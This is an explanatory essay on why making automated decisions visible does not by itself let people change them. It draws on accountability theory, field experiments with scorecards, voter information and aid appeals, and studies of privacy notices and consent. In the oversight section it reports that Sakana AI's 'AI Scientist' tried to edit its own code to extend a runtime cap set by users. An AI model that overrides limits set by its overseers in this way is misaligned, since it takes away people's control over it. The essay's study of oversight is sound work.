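# Transparency and human control: when seeing an AI decision lets people change it

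## What is the difference between seeing a decision and being able to change it?

Algorithmic transparency means that people outside an organisation can get information about its automated decisions, or about the software and the organisation behind them. A decision counts as automated when software makes it, or when the software's output settles it in practice. Banks decide on loans this way, and some employers sort job applications with similar tools. Lawmakers and companies have responded by promising to tell people when a system is in use, to explain its results or to log what it did. People who can see a decision cannot necessarily correct, stop or reverse it, though many of these promises assume they can.

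### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan and the bank's software rejects her. A credit agency has merged her file with that of another woman with the same name, so the software has counted the other woman's debt against her. The applicant is the affected person, meaning the one who bears the consequences. She knows only that she was refused. She can try a second bank, but if it buys the same file, it will probably refuse her too.

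A bank might give a loan applicant notice that it uses software to decide applications. If she reads the notice before applying, she can go to a bank where a loan officer decides. If she reads it after the decision, she at least knows what kind of thing to complain about. But every applicant gets the same notice, so she can't learn anything from it about her own case.

Suppose the bank now gives her an explanation, an account of why this particular decision came out as it did. It writes that her monthly repayments are too high for her income. She has only one small debt, so she has reason to suspect a mistake. The bank might instead have sent a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, it might have told her that the software would have approved her if her repayments were £200 a month lower. An applicant with an accurate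 file could use that information to pay off some debt and apply again, but this woman's file has been merged with a stranger's, so she would be trying to pay off the stranger's debt.

Evidentiary access is access to the data, outputs or tests that someone needs to prove a decision wrong. With it, a woman might find in her file a loan she never took out, registered to an address in a town where she has never lived. She can then prove the mistake, but this access alone doesn't require anyone to look at her proof.

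A hearing obliges someone to consider a person's challenge to a refusal. The body that hears and judges the challenge, whether an appeals panel, a regulator or a court, is called a forum. If the forum can order a new decision, the challenge is contestation, which means disputing a decision's correctness, fairness or lawfulness before someone who can change it. If the forum can only recommend a new decision, the refusal may stand even when the forum agrees with the person.

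The last step is a remedy, which is whatever a successful challenger gets, such as a corrected file, a reversal, compensation, or perhaps a halt to the use of the software. The outcome changes only at this point. Even then, the remedy may arrive after the seller has found another buyer for the car, and it may help only her. The next applicant with a common name will run into the same fault unless somebody makes the agency change how it matches files.

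The notice, the explanation and the file gave her transparency, while the hearing and the remedy gave her leverage. Leverage is the ability to change an outcome, or to impose a burden on the decision-maker that makes a change likely. A person can have leverage with hardly any transparency. A bank could let any refused applicant demand human review, in which an employee with authority to change the result looks at the case again, but tell her nothing about the reasons. She might well get her loan without ever hearing of the other woman.

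### Accountability, oversight and control

Accountability is a relationship between people who hold power and people entitled to judge how they use it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, break it into three elements: standards that the power-holder has to meet, a judgement by someone with the right to make it, and penalties, or sanctions, for falling short. For the bank, the standard might be a duty to lend on accurate records, the judgement might be a regulator's finding that it did not, and the sanction might be a fine. A sanction is different from a remedy, because the bank could pay the fine without giving the woman a loan, or give her the loan without being fined.

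Grant and Keohane argue that accountability requires information, sanctions, and agreement on who may hold whom to account. In their delegation model, power-holders answer to those who gave them power, while in their participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions. World Bank officials answer to the governments that empowered the bank, but critics object that it does not answer to the poor people who live with its policies. Similarly, a commercial bank's managers may answer strictly to shareholders for every bad loan but not answer at all to the applicants they refuse.

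Scholars disagree about what counts as accountability. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, distinguishes soft accountability, which is having to answer for one's conduct, from hard accountability, which adds the possibility of sanctions. He also distinguishes opaque transparency, where the published information does not reveal how an institution actually behaves, from clear transparency, where it does. According to Fox, publishing information does not automatically make an institution answer for its conduct, nor does having to answer automatically lead to consequences.

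*Accountability Keywords* (Fox, 2022) reports that some people think having to answer is enough for accountability, because they regard it as a consequence in itself. Some efforts to reduce medical errors deliberately encourage frank admission without punishment, so that people can learn from honest mistakes. Other people hold that there is no accountability unless proven abuses are punished. Fox also notes that a defendant in an American court can decline to testify and still be punished. Soft accountability, which requires answers but carries no punishment, has some value for the refused applicant, since an employee who must justify the refusal may open the file for the first time. But the bank can still read the file, agree that it is wrong and do nothing.

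Accountability mechanisms, such as impeachment, work after the fact. Grant and Keohane contrast them with checks and balances, such as the American president's veto, which prevent an action by requiring someone else's cooperation. The prospect of a sanction can restrain people beforehand, but where harm is quick or irreversible, someone has to be able to step in while it is happening.

Seeing a decision lets a person monitor it, while changing it requires the authority and practical ability to intervene. Oversight combines the two. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight by the same two parts, and warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list what an effective overseer needs: causal power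 over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which a person too bored to keep watching lacks), and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only observe does not meet these conditions, and neither does someone with what they call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a job in which nobody takes account of what the overseer does.

Oversight aims at control, which means that human judgements about what a system should do reliably determine what it does. People can oversee a system attentively and still not control it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing its "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research. Users could cap how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the cap, the system tried to edit the code to extend it. The developers' monitoring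 caught this, but the limit they had set did not determine what the system did.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines "control" and "oversight" differently. It uses "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for later review or for policy and governance, so an appeal to a human reviewer counts as remedial oversight. The paper also claims that oversight needs some means of control if it aims to prevent harm and not only repair it, which holds under either set of definitions.

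### The four premises

People who move from "visible" to "controlled" seldom write the argument out. It has four premises:

1. The decision-maker discloses information about the decision.
2. Someone outside understands it well enough to judge the decision.
3. That person can act on what they have understood.
4. The decision-maker must respond, by changing the outcome or by bearing a cost that makes a change likely.

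Therefore people outside have some control over the decision.

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. If the bank discloses nothing, the woman has nothing on which to base a challenge. If it sends her the software's entire code, she has plenty of information but can't understand it. She may understand the decision perfectly but find that the deadline for appeals has passed, or that a lawyer would cost more than the loan. Or she may send a careful letter with the proof attached, but the bank is free to file it unread. If it does, she understands the decision better but still hasn't changed it.

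The third premise includes time, which is easy to overlook. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it among the conditions for real review, along with usable evidence, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. Without these, a reviewer's approval becomes largely a formality.

Sometimes one person understands what is wrong with a decision and another has the right to challenge it. A statistician at a university may understand how credit agencies mistreat people with common names but have no standing to appeal. The applicant can appeal but lacks the statistical knowledge to explain the problem. Nothing happens until the two meet, for example through an advice centre or a newspaper.

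All four premises are also less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If, to take invented figures, each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Real premises are not independent, since a good lawyer improves both a client's understanding and her ability to act. Still, an arrangement can fail most of the people who go through it even when each premise usually holds.

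Visibility is still needed. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is no help to a user who cannot tell what an AI agent has done or when to pause it. Even the applicant who demands a review without knowing the reasons relies on the reviewer to see what she cannot. But control does not always depend on disclosure to the people affected. A legal cap on interest rates can restrain a bank whether or not any borrower learns how it prices its loans. The inference needs the four premises when someone offers visibility as the source of control.

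### Three routes from seeing to changing

People outside an organisation can turn what they see into pressure by choosing another provider, challenging the decision, or getting an outside body to intervene. Grant and Keohane describe similar options in more detail, listing seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. In the market mechanism, investors and consumers withdraw, and the power-holder loses capital or pays more for it. The legal mechanism works through the courts. Supervisory and fiscal mechanisms depend on bodies that can restrict what an organisation does or cut its budget. The other three are hierarchical discipline inside organisations, the judgement of peers, and public reputation, which they reserve for cases where the other means are unavailable and the costs are diffuse.

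The three routes require very different things of the refused woman. She can switch banks without understanding much, but another bank has to accept her, and the original refusal still stands. Her switching hurts the first bank only if many others do the same. Challenging the refusal can reverse it, but this takes the most proof and persistence on her part. A regulator could change the practice for every applicant, including those who never understood what happened to them. Whether it does depends on its powers and its other work, and it may never reopen her case.

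The routes can also strengthen one another. Fox (2015) writes in *Social Accountability*, a reinterpretation of evaluations of projects to promote citizen voice, that "voice needs teeth to have bite – but teeth may not bite without voice." He criticises field experiments for their optimistic assumptions about the power of information alone, and finds more promise where people can organise and the state has the capacity to respond. In the loan case, an applicant with no regulator behind her can rely only on the bank's goodwill, and a regulator may not know where to look if it hears no complaints.

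### Can exposure do the work alone?

A much older line of thought gives publicity a larger role. In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1913), an American lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, repeated the saying that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants" and electric light "the most efficient policeman". He was writing against the investment bankers whom reformers called the Money Trust. He reported that the syndicate that promoted the steel trust had taken securities yielding $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work. He wanted the law to make bankers print such fees, in large type, on every circular and advertisement that offered a security, but for the most part not to set the fees. He expected investors who saw an unreasonable fee to "strike" by refusing to buy, which would make fees adjust.

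Brandeis was more careful than the slogan. He wanted the disclosure to reach investors, and he wanted no investor to be able to waive it. He thought filing a statement with an official would be almost useless, and he partly blamed the failure of an earlier British law on its reliance on filing. His scheme provides for all four premises: the banker discloses the fee, large type makes it hard to miss, the investor can keep her money, and a banker who cannot sell securities has to respond. His evidence is weaker. Over a few weeks on the London market, the public had bought only about a tenth of nine issues worth some $136 million, and a newspaper attributed this to resentment of underwriters' commissions. This is one newspaper's explanation for a short period, and it concerns investors' suspicions rather than the effect of a rule requiring bankers to print their fees.

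In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford argue that people wrongly equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal. Exposure may have no effect on those it cannot embarrass or otherwise hurt, and their example is the data-broker industry. An organisation can release so many records that readers never find the one that matters. Engineers with complete access to their own image-recognition systems have failed to find the source of an error. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone has studied a snapshot of it.

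Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people, data and institutions it connects, as well as inside it. In the case of the merged credit file, an expert who inspected the bank's software would find it working as its designers intended, because the fault lies in how another company matches names. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often openness fails, but their examples show that disclosure does not automatically lead to understanding, or understanding to power.

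The publicity that Brandeis compared to a policeman can also work in advance, since people may behave better when they expect to be watched. Grant and Keohane allow for this, but they attribute the effect to the anticipation of sanctions, so a watcher who can impose none has little power to deter. Shame might deter people instead, but Fox observes that although transparency mobilises shame, the shameless may not be vulnerable to it. Brandeis could rely on stronger pressure because his bankers needed investors' money. The refused applicant can't threaten to withhold her custom, because the bank has already declined it. Publicity can help her only if it reaches someone whose displeasure the bank has reason to fear. Judging how often exposure alone has moved an institution requires looking at the record of actual disclosure programmes.

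## When has disclosure changed how institutions behave?

Most of the strong evidence on disclosure comes from clinics, schools, elections and foreign aid, where researchers could compare places that received information with places that did not. None of this evidence involves AI, but it is relevant to how people respond to disclosures about an AI system. A law that makes a bank publish information about its software works only if somebody notices and then does something the bank wants to avoid. Researchers have tested those steps many times in other settings. Their studies can't show whether outsiders would understand an AI model, or whether they could act before a fast system had finished.

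### The action cycle

In their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil described what successful transparency policies have in common as an "action cycle". Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, set out its four steps, with public services such as clinics as their main example:

1. Users notice the information. It has to reach them in a form they understand, and they have to care about it. Suppose patients learn that the nurses at their clinic miss half their shifts.
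2. Users act on it. They go to another clinic, or they complain together to the district health office.
3. The clinic's staff notice what the users do, and it matters to them. They might lose income, or fear for their jobs or their standing in the village.
4. The staff respond constructively, which here means coming to work.

News of the response is itself new information, so the cycle can start again. If any step fails, the programme fails.

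These steps largely match the four premises that lead from visibility to control, but they separate feeling pressure from responding well to it. Nurses under pressure, for example, could sign the attendance register and go home. A bank that had to publish its approval rate could raise it by discouraging weak applicants from applying.

Even starting the cycle is harder than reformers tend to assume. Kosack and Fung point out that a service can be bad by international standards without dissatisfying its users. A report card gives such users no reason to act. Some patients prefer traditional healers to the clinic, and some parents have never seen a good school or live where a primary education hardly raises earnings.

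### Sixteen field experiments

Kosack and Fung found 66 studies of transparency and development and focused on the 16 that were experiments. Fifteen were randomised trials, and the other was a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers determined who got the information. Eleven of the 16 reported an improvement, mostly in health or education. Kosack and Fung then sorted the experiments by whether users could choose another provider and, if not, by whether anyone in charge wanted the service to improve.

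| Setting | Experiments | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Users can choose between providers | 2 | 2 |
| No choice, unwilling providers, users press them directly | 10 | 6 |
| No choice, unwilling providers, willing officials above them | 3 | 3 |
| No choice, nobody willing | 1 | 0 |

Competition helped in Punjab, Pakistan, where researchers gave parents report cards on the public and private schools in their villages. Children's learning rose by 0.10 standard deviations, and private schools cut their fees by 21%. In Uganda, where parents had less choice of schools, newspapers told communities how much money their schools should have received and how much had arrived. Less money went missing afterwards, probably because people complained to officials above the ones who were diverting it. In a trial in India, nurses had to stamp their time of arrival so that officials could dock their pay for absence.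 This worked for a few months, until local administrators were no longer willing to enforce the penalties and let nurses claim more and more "exempt" days.

The pattern makes sense, but it rests on only sixteen trials. All five trials with competition or willing officials succeeded, compared with six of the other eleven. If these conditions made no difference, chance would still put all five failures among those eleven about one time in ten (462 of the 4,368 ways to spread five failures over sixteen trials). Willingness is also hard to judge in advance. Kosack and Fung inferred it from the published studies, and some providers who had looked unwilling cooperated once a trial began. Kosack and Fung describe their scheme as a guide to possible routes, not a way to make predictions.

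The trials also differed in what people were told. In all five unsuccessful trials, the information covered only the provider's performance, while in eight of the eleven successful ones it included what citizens were entitled to. A bank that explained a refusal but left out the customer's right to a review would be making the same omission, though sixteen trials are too few to prove that the omission caused the failures.

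### Health scorecards in Uganda

The best-known success among the sixteen is a trial that Björkman and Svensson began in rural Uganda in 2004. They randomly chose 25 of 50 public clinics for the programme. Residents and staff received a report card comparing their clinic with others, then met to agree on a plan for improving it. The clinics got no extra nurses, drugs or equipment. A year later, according to Kosack and Fung, under-five mortality was 33% lower in these communities than in the others, and the programme had cost about $3 per household.

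A later paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017), gives the one-year fall in under-five mortality as 26%. More than four years after the start, mortality was still 23% lower, although the organisers had done very little in the meantime. The paper also reports a trial of a cheaper version at 13 other clinics, which held the meetings without the report cards. Compared with 12 clinics that got neither, it had no effect on the quality of care or on health. The plans made at the meetings may explain the difference. People without figures on staff performance mostly asked for more support from the government and charities, while those with the figures focused on absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, which they could deal with themselves. The cheaper trial was small and could reliably detect only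 a fall in child deaths of around 40% or more, so it may have missed a moderate benefit.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) tested a larger programme modelled as closely as possible on the original. The main analysis covers 7,288 households and 187 health centres in 16 Ugandan districts. At the centres chosen for the programme, facilitators presented report cards, held separate meetings for residents and staff, and then brought both groups together to sign a "social contract". The facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

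Twenty months after the start, neither child mortality nor use of the centres had changed. The quality of treatment had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08, both small effects. Key drugs ran out less often. But residents were no more likely to monitor the staff, and the staff did not report feeling more pressure from them. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme influenced health workers directly. The second and third steps of the action cycle, in which users act and providers feel the pressure, seem not to have happened.

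The two trials may differ because child mortality in Uganda had fallen. Under-five mortality was 117 per 1,000 live births in 2004 and 59 when the second trial began in 2014, so better clinics had fewer deaths to prevent. Raffler and colleagues found some support for this in their own data, since child deaths did fall in the areas where they had been most common. The original trial may also have been too small. Bailey and Mujune (2021), in *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, consider it statistically underpowered. Small trials that find an effect often overestimate it, because a modest estimate would not have stood out from chance. The four-year results only partly address this concern, because they come from the same fifty clinics, and a chance difference between the groups in 2004 could still have affected the results in 2009.

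Bailey and Mujune also question how the second trial measured community monitoring. The researchers asked residents whether they went to village meetings, whether the meetings discussed the health centre, and whether the community would find out about a lazy or absent worker. A delegation to the district office would not have shown up in those answers. The criticism is reasonable, though Bailey directed the programme in that trial and so has a stake in how people read its results.

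A third explanation, from Raffler and colleagues, is that patients could not punish bad health workers and so had little reason to monitor them. Subcounty health officials could punish them, and treatment quality improved nearly twice as much where these officials came to the meetings. This is only weak evidence, because the officials were not assigned at random and may have preferred to visit centres that were already trying harder. It does fit Fox's argument that "voice" needs "teeth". He calls projects that rely mainly on information "tactical", and regards field experiments as tests of only that kind of project. If he is right, the second Ugandan trial is evidence against handing out scorecards alone, but we can learn little from it about scorecards backed by an inspector.

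### Telling voters about their politicians

Voters can remove a politician from office. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether information makes them use that power. The project, Metaketa I, planned seven trials in developing countries. Six went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The teams agreed on their measures and analysis before collecting any results, and committed to publishing whatever they found. Researchers and journals tend to favour positive results, so ordinary reviews of published experiments can make disclosure look more effective than it is.

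In the two months before an election, the teams sent individual voters flyers, text messages or videos about the politicians in office. In Brazil, for example, voters learned whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts. The researchers counted information as good news if it was better than what a voter already believed, and bad news if it was worse. Good news should have raised support for the politician and bad news should have lowered it. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support by 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4, but neither effect was reliably different from zero. The researchers then reran the analysis in thousands of other defensible ways, and fewer than 1% of those analyses gave a significant effect on how people voted.

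Voters were given the information, but on average it did not change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort, so they had no new reason to vote differently. In some of the trials, many voters had not understood it. The project could reliably detect only changes of about five votes in every hundred or more, so smaller effects remain possible and could matter in a close race.

Most of the voters got their information in private, much as bank customers do when they get a notice about an automated decision. Three of the teams also presented it in public, where people could see that their neighbours knew it too. Good news then had a large effect, though mainly because of one trial. Bad news still had no effect, so public exposure did not lead voters to punish bad performance.

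### Aid projects and the right to appeal a refusal

In all these experiments, somebody had already obtained the information, but often an institution holds it and would rather not release it. An access-to-information policy gives people the right to request documents, but staff can refuse requests that would embarrass them, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a refusal is justified. Some policies therefore let the requester appeal to a body independent of the staff. Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, examined whether such appeals make a difference to foreign aid.

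They collected ratings for 20,686 aid projects in 183 countries, begun between 1956 and 2016 and paid for by 12 donor agencies such as the World Bank. Donors' staff and independent evaluators rated the projects from 1 to 6, based on whether they met their goals and used their resources well. Donors adopted their policies in different years, which makes a "difference-in-differences" comparison possible. In an invented example, one donor's average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.4 after it adopts a policy, while the average at donors without one rises from 4.0 to 4.1 over the same years. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points. This method removes fixed differences between donors, such as one rating more generously, and anything that affects all donors equally.

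Access policies in general made almost no difference to ratings (an estimated 0.02 points). Policies that included an independent appeal were associated with ratings 0.29 points higher, enough to move a project from the middle of the ranking to almost the 60th percentile. Ratings showed no improvement under policies without one.

The appeals themselves probably repaired few projects. The World Bank decided only 71 between 2010 and mid-2019, and in all but ten cases the project was over before the final decision. Honig and colleagues think that staff instead take more care because someone might appeal, which they call a "shadow of the future" effect. They describe an activist from the Turkish city of Bartın who in 2011 asked the World Bank for information about a disaster recovery project. The bank refused, and she lost two appeals because it did not have the records she requested. But its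 staff in Ankara had to translate and scan many documents for the appeals, and one of them recalled that they "were all frightened". The staff followed internal rules more closely afterwards.

The World Bank's wider records are consistent with the story from Bartın. After an appeal about a project in one country, later projects in that country got higher ratings, and the bank spent a larger share of their budgets on supervision. Improvements were bigger after successful appeals, but ratings also rose after unsuccessful ones. Once outsiders could appeal at the Asian Development Bank, the average number of requests per year rose almost fortyfold, and the share that the bank refused fell by more than 90 percentage points.

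An appeal of this kind can force the release of a document, but it can't make anyone fix a project. A refused borrower's appeal, by contrast, seeks to reverse the bank's decision. Someone still has to use the document, and the benefit was larger in countries with a freer press and more active civic groups. It was about zero where the rule of law was strong and corruption was under control, presumably because other checks already served the same purpose.

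This study is less certain than its number of projects suggests, because it compares policies adopted by only 12 donors, and the World Bank alone accounts for about half of the ratings. Nine of the 12 had an independent appeal by 2016, but six of those introduced it together with their first access policy. Only the World Bank and the Asian and African development banks added an appeal to an existing policy, all between 2010 and 2012. The most direct comparison, of the same donor with and without an appeal, therefore depends on three banks that rewrote their rules at about the same time. If those banks were also improving for some other reason, the study would attribute that improvement to the appeals.

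Honig and colleagues could not rule this out by allowing for a separate trend at each donor, because those trends would have absorbed the effect they wanted to measure. In other checks, leaving out the World Bank gave similar results, and the ratings showed no sign of rising before appeals were introduced. Another strict rule, that documents are public unless there is a compelling reason to withhold them, had no comparable effect, so the appeals were probably not just a sign of a stricter policy. The finding is plausible and fairly well tested, but it comes from one unusual kind of institution.

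The mechanism could partly carry over to AI. Software may refuse a loan in seconds, but people spend months building and testing it, and they might take more care if an outsider could later force the release of their test results. They would have to build that caution into the design, since the possibility of an appeal won't make the software itself more careful. The activist in the Bartın case lost because the records did not exist, and a right to see an AI system's log is equally useless if nobody kept one.

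### Does reputation deter misconduct by itself?

Disclosure may work without appeals or penalties, because institutions care about their reputation and behave better when they expect exposure. The original Ugandan trial is the best evidence for this. Each clinic had a committee to link it to the community, and although the committee had no authority to sanction staff, care improved and the improvement lasted. An Indonesian experiment that Kosack and Fung review is harder to interpret. Government audits of local road projects reduced the amount of missing materials, and officials read the results aloud at village meetings, where a culprit would have to face the neighbours. Since a government audit is itself a threat, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to shame.

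Grossman and Michelitch (2018) come closer to a direct test. A Ugandan civil society organisation published yearly scorecards on how well politicians in 20 district governments did their jobs. It then spread the scorecards among the constituents of randomly chosen politicians. Those politicians improved their work only where they faced real competition. Politicians in safe seats could presumably feel embarrassed too, but they did not change how they worked. Public services stayed the same in both kinds of constituency.

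Public disclosure doesn't embarrass everyone. Kosack and Fung retell an account of a village meeting in Uttar Pradesh, India, in 2006, where parents learned that their children had done very badly on a test. One father told the headmaster that he had kept his son out of the fields for five years for nothing. The headmaster answered that "the children of donkeys are also donkeys". He evidently did not mind being confronted with the results in public.

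The aid study is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that concern for reputation changes how institutions behave. Access policies without an appeal did not improve projects, but they may not have produced much publicity, since staff could refuse requests that would have embarrassed them. The study does suggest that anyone relying on reputation first needs a way to make damaging facts public.

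Raffler and colleagues doubt that health workers who improve because they expect pressure will keep it up once they see that no sanction follows. The original Ugandan trial counts against this view, because its effects lasted more than four years without much follow-up. A village nurse may need no formal sanction because she has to face her patients every day, but the people who build a bank's lending software rarely meet anyone it has refused.

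## What happened when notice was the main protection?

Notice-and-consent rules rely on a company's need for customers, which remains even where shame has no effect. The company tells people its terms, and anyone who dislikes them can refuse. If enough people refuse, the company has a reason to offer better terms, as Brandeis hoped bankers would. Officials don't have to decide which terms are acceptable, and people who care about different things can make different choices.

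Notice can fail to protect people in two ways. One job seeker skips a notice that an employer uses screening software, so she agrees to something she might have rejected. Another reads the whole notice and dislikes it, but applies anyway because his rent is due. A shorter notice might help her, but he needs a way to refuse the software and still compete for the job.

### How silence came to count as consent

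Privacy law has long used notice and consent, and *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes two versions. In the United States, a company usually posts a privacy policy and treats people as having consented if they keep using its service or don't opt out. In the European Union, a company that relies on consent must have people give it through an action, such as ticking a box.

The American version began in the late 1990s, when websites started posting privacy policies voluntarily. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, told Congress that people could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box". The commission also took action against companies that broke the promises in their policies, though this gave people little protection when a policy promised little. Solove thinks the policies would have meant little without this enforcement, because few people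 sued over broken promises and most of those cases faltered.

Consent also affects what people can complain about later. Solove borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" for how consent makes an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as an invitation turns a trespasser into a guest. If someone clicks "agree" on a notice without reading it, the company may gain permission for something she never knew about, leaving her with a weaker argument against it than she had before the notice.

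### What people read before they agree

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested whether people read privacy policies and terms of service by asking 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and 74% did. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though an average adult would have needed about half an hour to read it. All the students then had to go through the terms of service, which should have taken about 15 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds.

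The terms contained two planted clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all the students (98%) missed the clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, who might be more careful because many older people say in surveys that they worry about privacy. Of these participants, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent about 70 seconds on its 7,727 words. In one survey, by contrast, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. The terms of service now required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% of participants accepted them.

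The experiments may exaggerate how careless people are. The older participants thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and were told that their accounts could be deleted afterwards, so they had less at stake than in a real sign-up. But people seem to read no more in ordinary life. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 users of software companies' websites and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms of service.

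The NameDrop study mainly tests whether people read, because refusing had very little consequence. Older participants who declined the terms simply went on to the next part of the survey, though they may not have known this beforehand. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also review an experiment in which presentation made a difference. When a 451-word policy sat behind a link, almost 80% of 64 participants agreed without opening it. People who saw the text directly looked at it for close to a minute, roughly half the time a full reading would take. Showing the text directly may therefore help if the notice is short, but it can't do much for a policy of 7,727 words.

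### Should the law stop requiring disclosures?

Some scholars think better design cannot fix such notices. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises Ben-Shahar's book with Carl Schneider against "mandated disclosure", meaning laws that make one party give another information before a decision. He argues that each disclosure contains too much information (the "overload problem") and that people receive too many disclosures (the "accumulation problem").

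Ben-Shahar's example is the American mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, tested new templates and produced a much clearer form, which did well in laboratory trials. But at a real closing, a borrower gets at least 50 forms, which can exceed a hundred pages in total. The bureau could improve its own form but had no authority to remove the others. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture that lawmakers overgraze, because each new disclosure takes attention from the rest and nobody who proposes one has to account for that loss.

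He therefore thinks little would be lost by abandoning mandated disclosure. He also rejects the argument that experts can read disclosures on the public's behalf, because he thinks good advisers mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it themselves. That is doubtful when the relevant facts are hidden. A consumer magazine can buy a toaster and test it, but it can't work out how an employer's software treats women without records that only the employer or its supplier holds.

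Bubb's *TMI?*, a review of the book, accepts that disclosures often fail to improve careful decisions, but notes that some instead try to push people's beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction by appealing to intuition, and so don't depend on careful reading. Bubb wants researchers to test which disclosures work, and thinks a presumption against all of them is as mistaken as blind faith in them. The field experiments in clinics and schools partly support this view, since most reported improvements.

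A critic writing in The Regulatory Review cites energy-efficiency labels, fuel-economy figures and company accounts as examples of successful disclosure. Having to report emissions may make a firm examine its own conduct, even if few customers read the report. Accounts that hide important facts can lead to private lawsuits or government enforcement. The critic doesn't measure these benefits, and some of the other examples, such as tax returns, are information that citizens give to the state. Company accounts are the most convincing case, because they have expert readers who can sell their shares or sue. A person who wants to join a social network quickly lacks that expertise and has little leverage over the company.

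### Too many choices to manage

Solove (2012) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that even someone who read and understood every notice could not control their personal data by making one decision at a time.

Someone who tried to read every notice would first run out of time. NameDrop's two documents for older adults totaled 12,468 words, which would take about 50 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading documents of that length for a hundred services would take 83 hours, and she would have to reread them whenever the services changed their terms.

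Solove's other objections would hold even if she had unlimited time. Many privacy harms come from combining data that different organisations collected. A pharmacy might record what she buys, a fitness app how she sleeps and a map service which clinic she visits. She could reasonably consent to each, but a company that obtained all three records could infer an illness she had told nobody about. She also can't weigh the risks of uses that nobody has yet thought of. In his 2024 article, Solove adds that even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data.

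The European approach asks for consent more often. This gives people more genuine opportunities to refuse, but the number of requests leads to what Solove calls "consent fatigue". Simplifying the requests also has a drawback, because a notice short enough to read tends to leave out important information.

Even so, Solove does not want to abolish consent. Some people willingly trade their data for discounts, and a government that fixed all the terms would override their choice. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving companies only weak permission. A company would still have to be loyal to its users and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk, whatever they had clicked. Solove and Hartzog (2024) similarly argue in *Kafka in the Age of AI* that giving individuals more control would not solve their powerlessness. Corren, another legal scholar, wants regulators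 to count the burden that consent places on individuals, as they already do for the burden of regulation on firms.

The argument about time is strong when people must deal with each company separately, but weaker if they can refuse hundreds at once.

### A refusal that takes one tap

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking a person's activity across other companies' apps and websites. The user sees a short question and can refuse with one tap. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that this in effect changed tracking from opt-out to opt-in. Users can also change one setting to stop all apps from asking.

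At first, very few people agreed to be tracked. PhoneArena's *New report says increasing number of iOS users seeing the value* reports that only 4% of American users had opted in a month after launch. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* gives two figures from Adjust, a company that analyses app use: 16% in May 2021 and 25% in its 2022 report. Adjust's figure for early 2026 was 38%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report*, so by that measure about six in ten people who saw the question still refused.

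Estimates vary between companies. According to IT Brief UK, Adjust's rival AppsFlyer put acceptance at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Rates based on answers leave out people who block all requests, since they never see the question. AppsFlyer estimates that 10–12% of users block all requests, so acceptance among all iPhone users is lower than the headline rates.

By contrast, 97% of the students in the first experiment agreed to NameDrop's privacy policy. The comparison is rough, because Apple shortened the question, changed the default and made refusal easy all at once, so nobody can tell from these figures which change mattered most. But they suggest that near-universal agreement to a long policy is poor evidence that people are content with it. The later rise in acceptance is also hard to interpret. Adjust suggests that better-designed prompts and messages probably contributed,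 along with greater familiarity. Users may have come to understand better what they were agreeing to, or app makers may have become better at persuading them.

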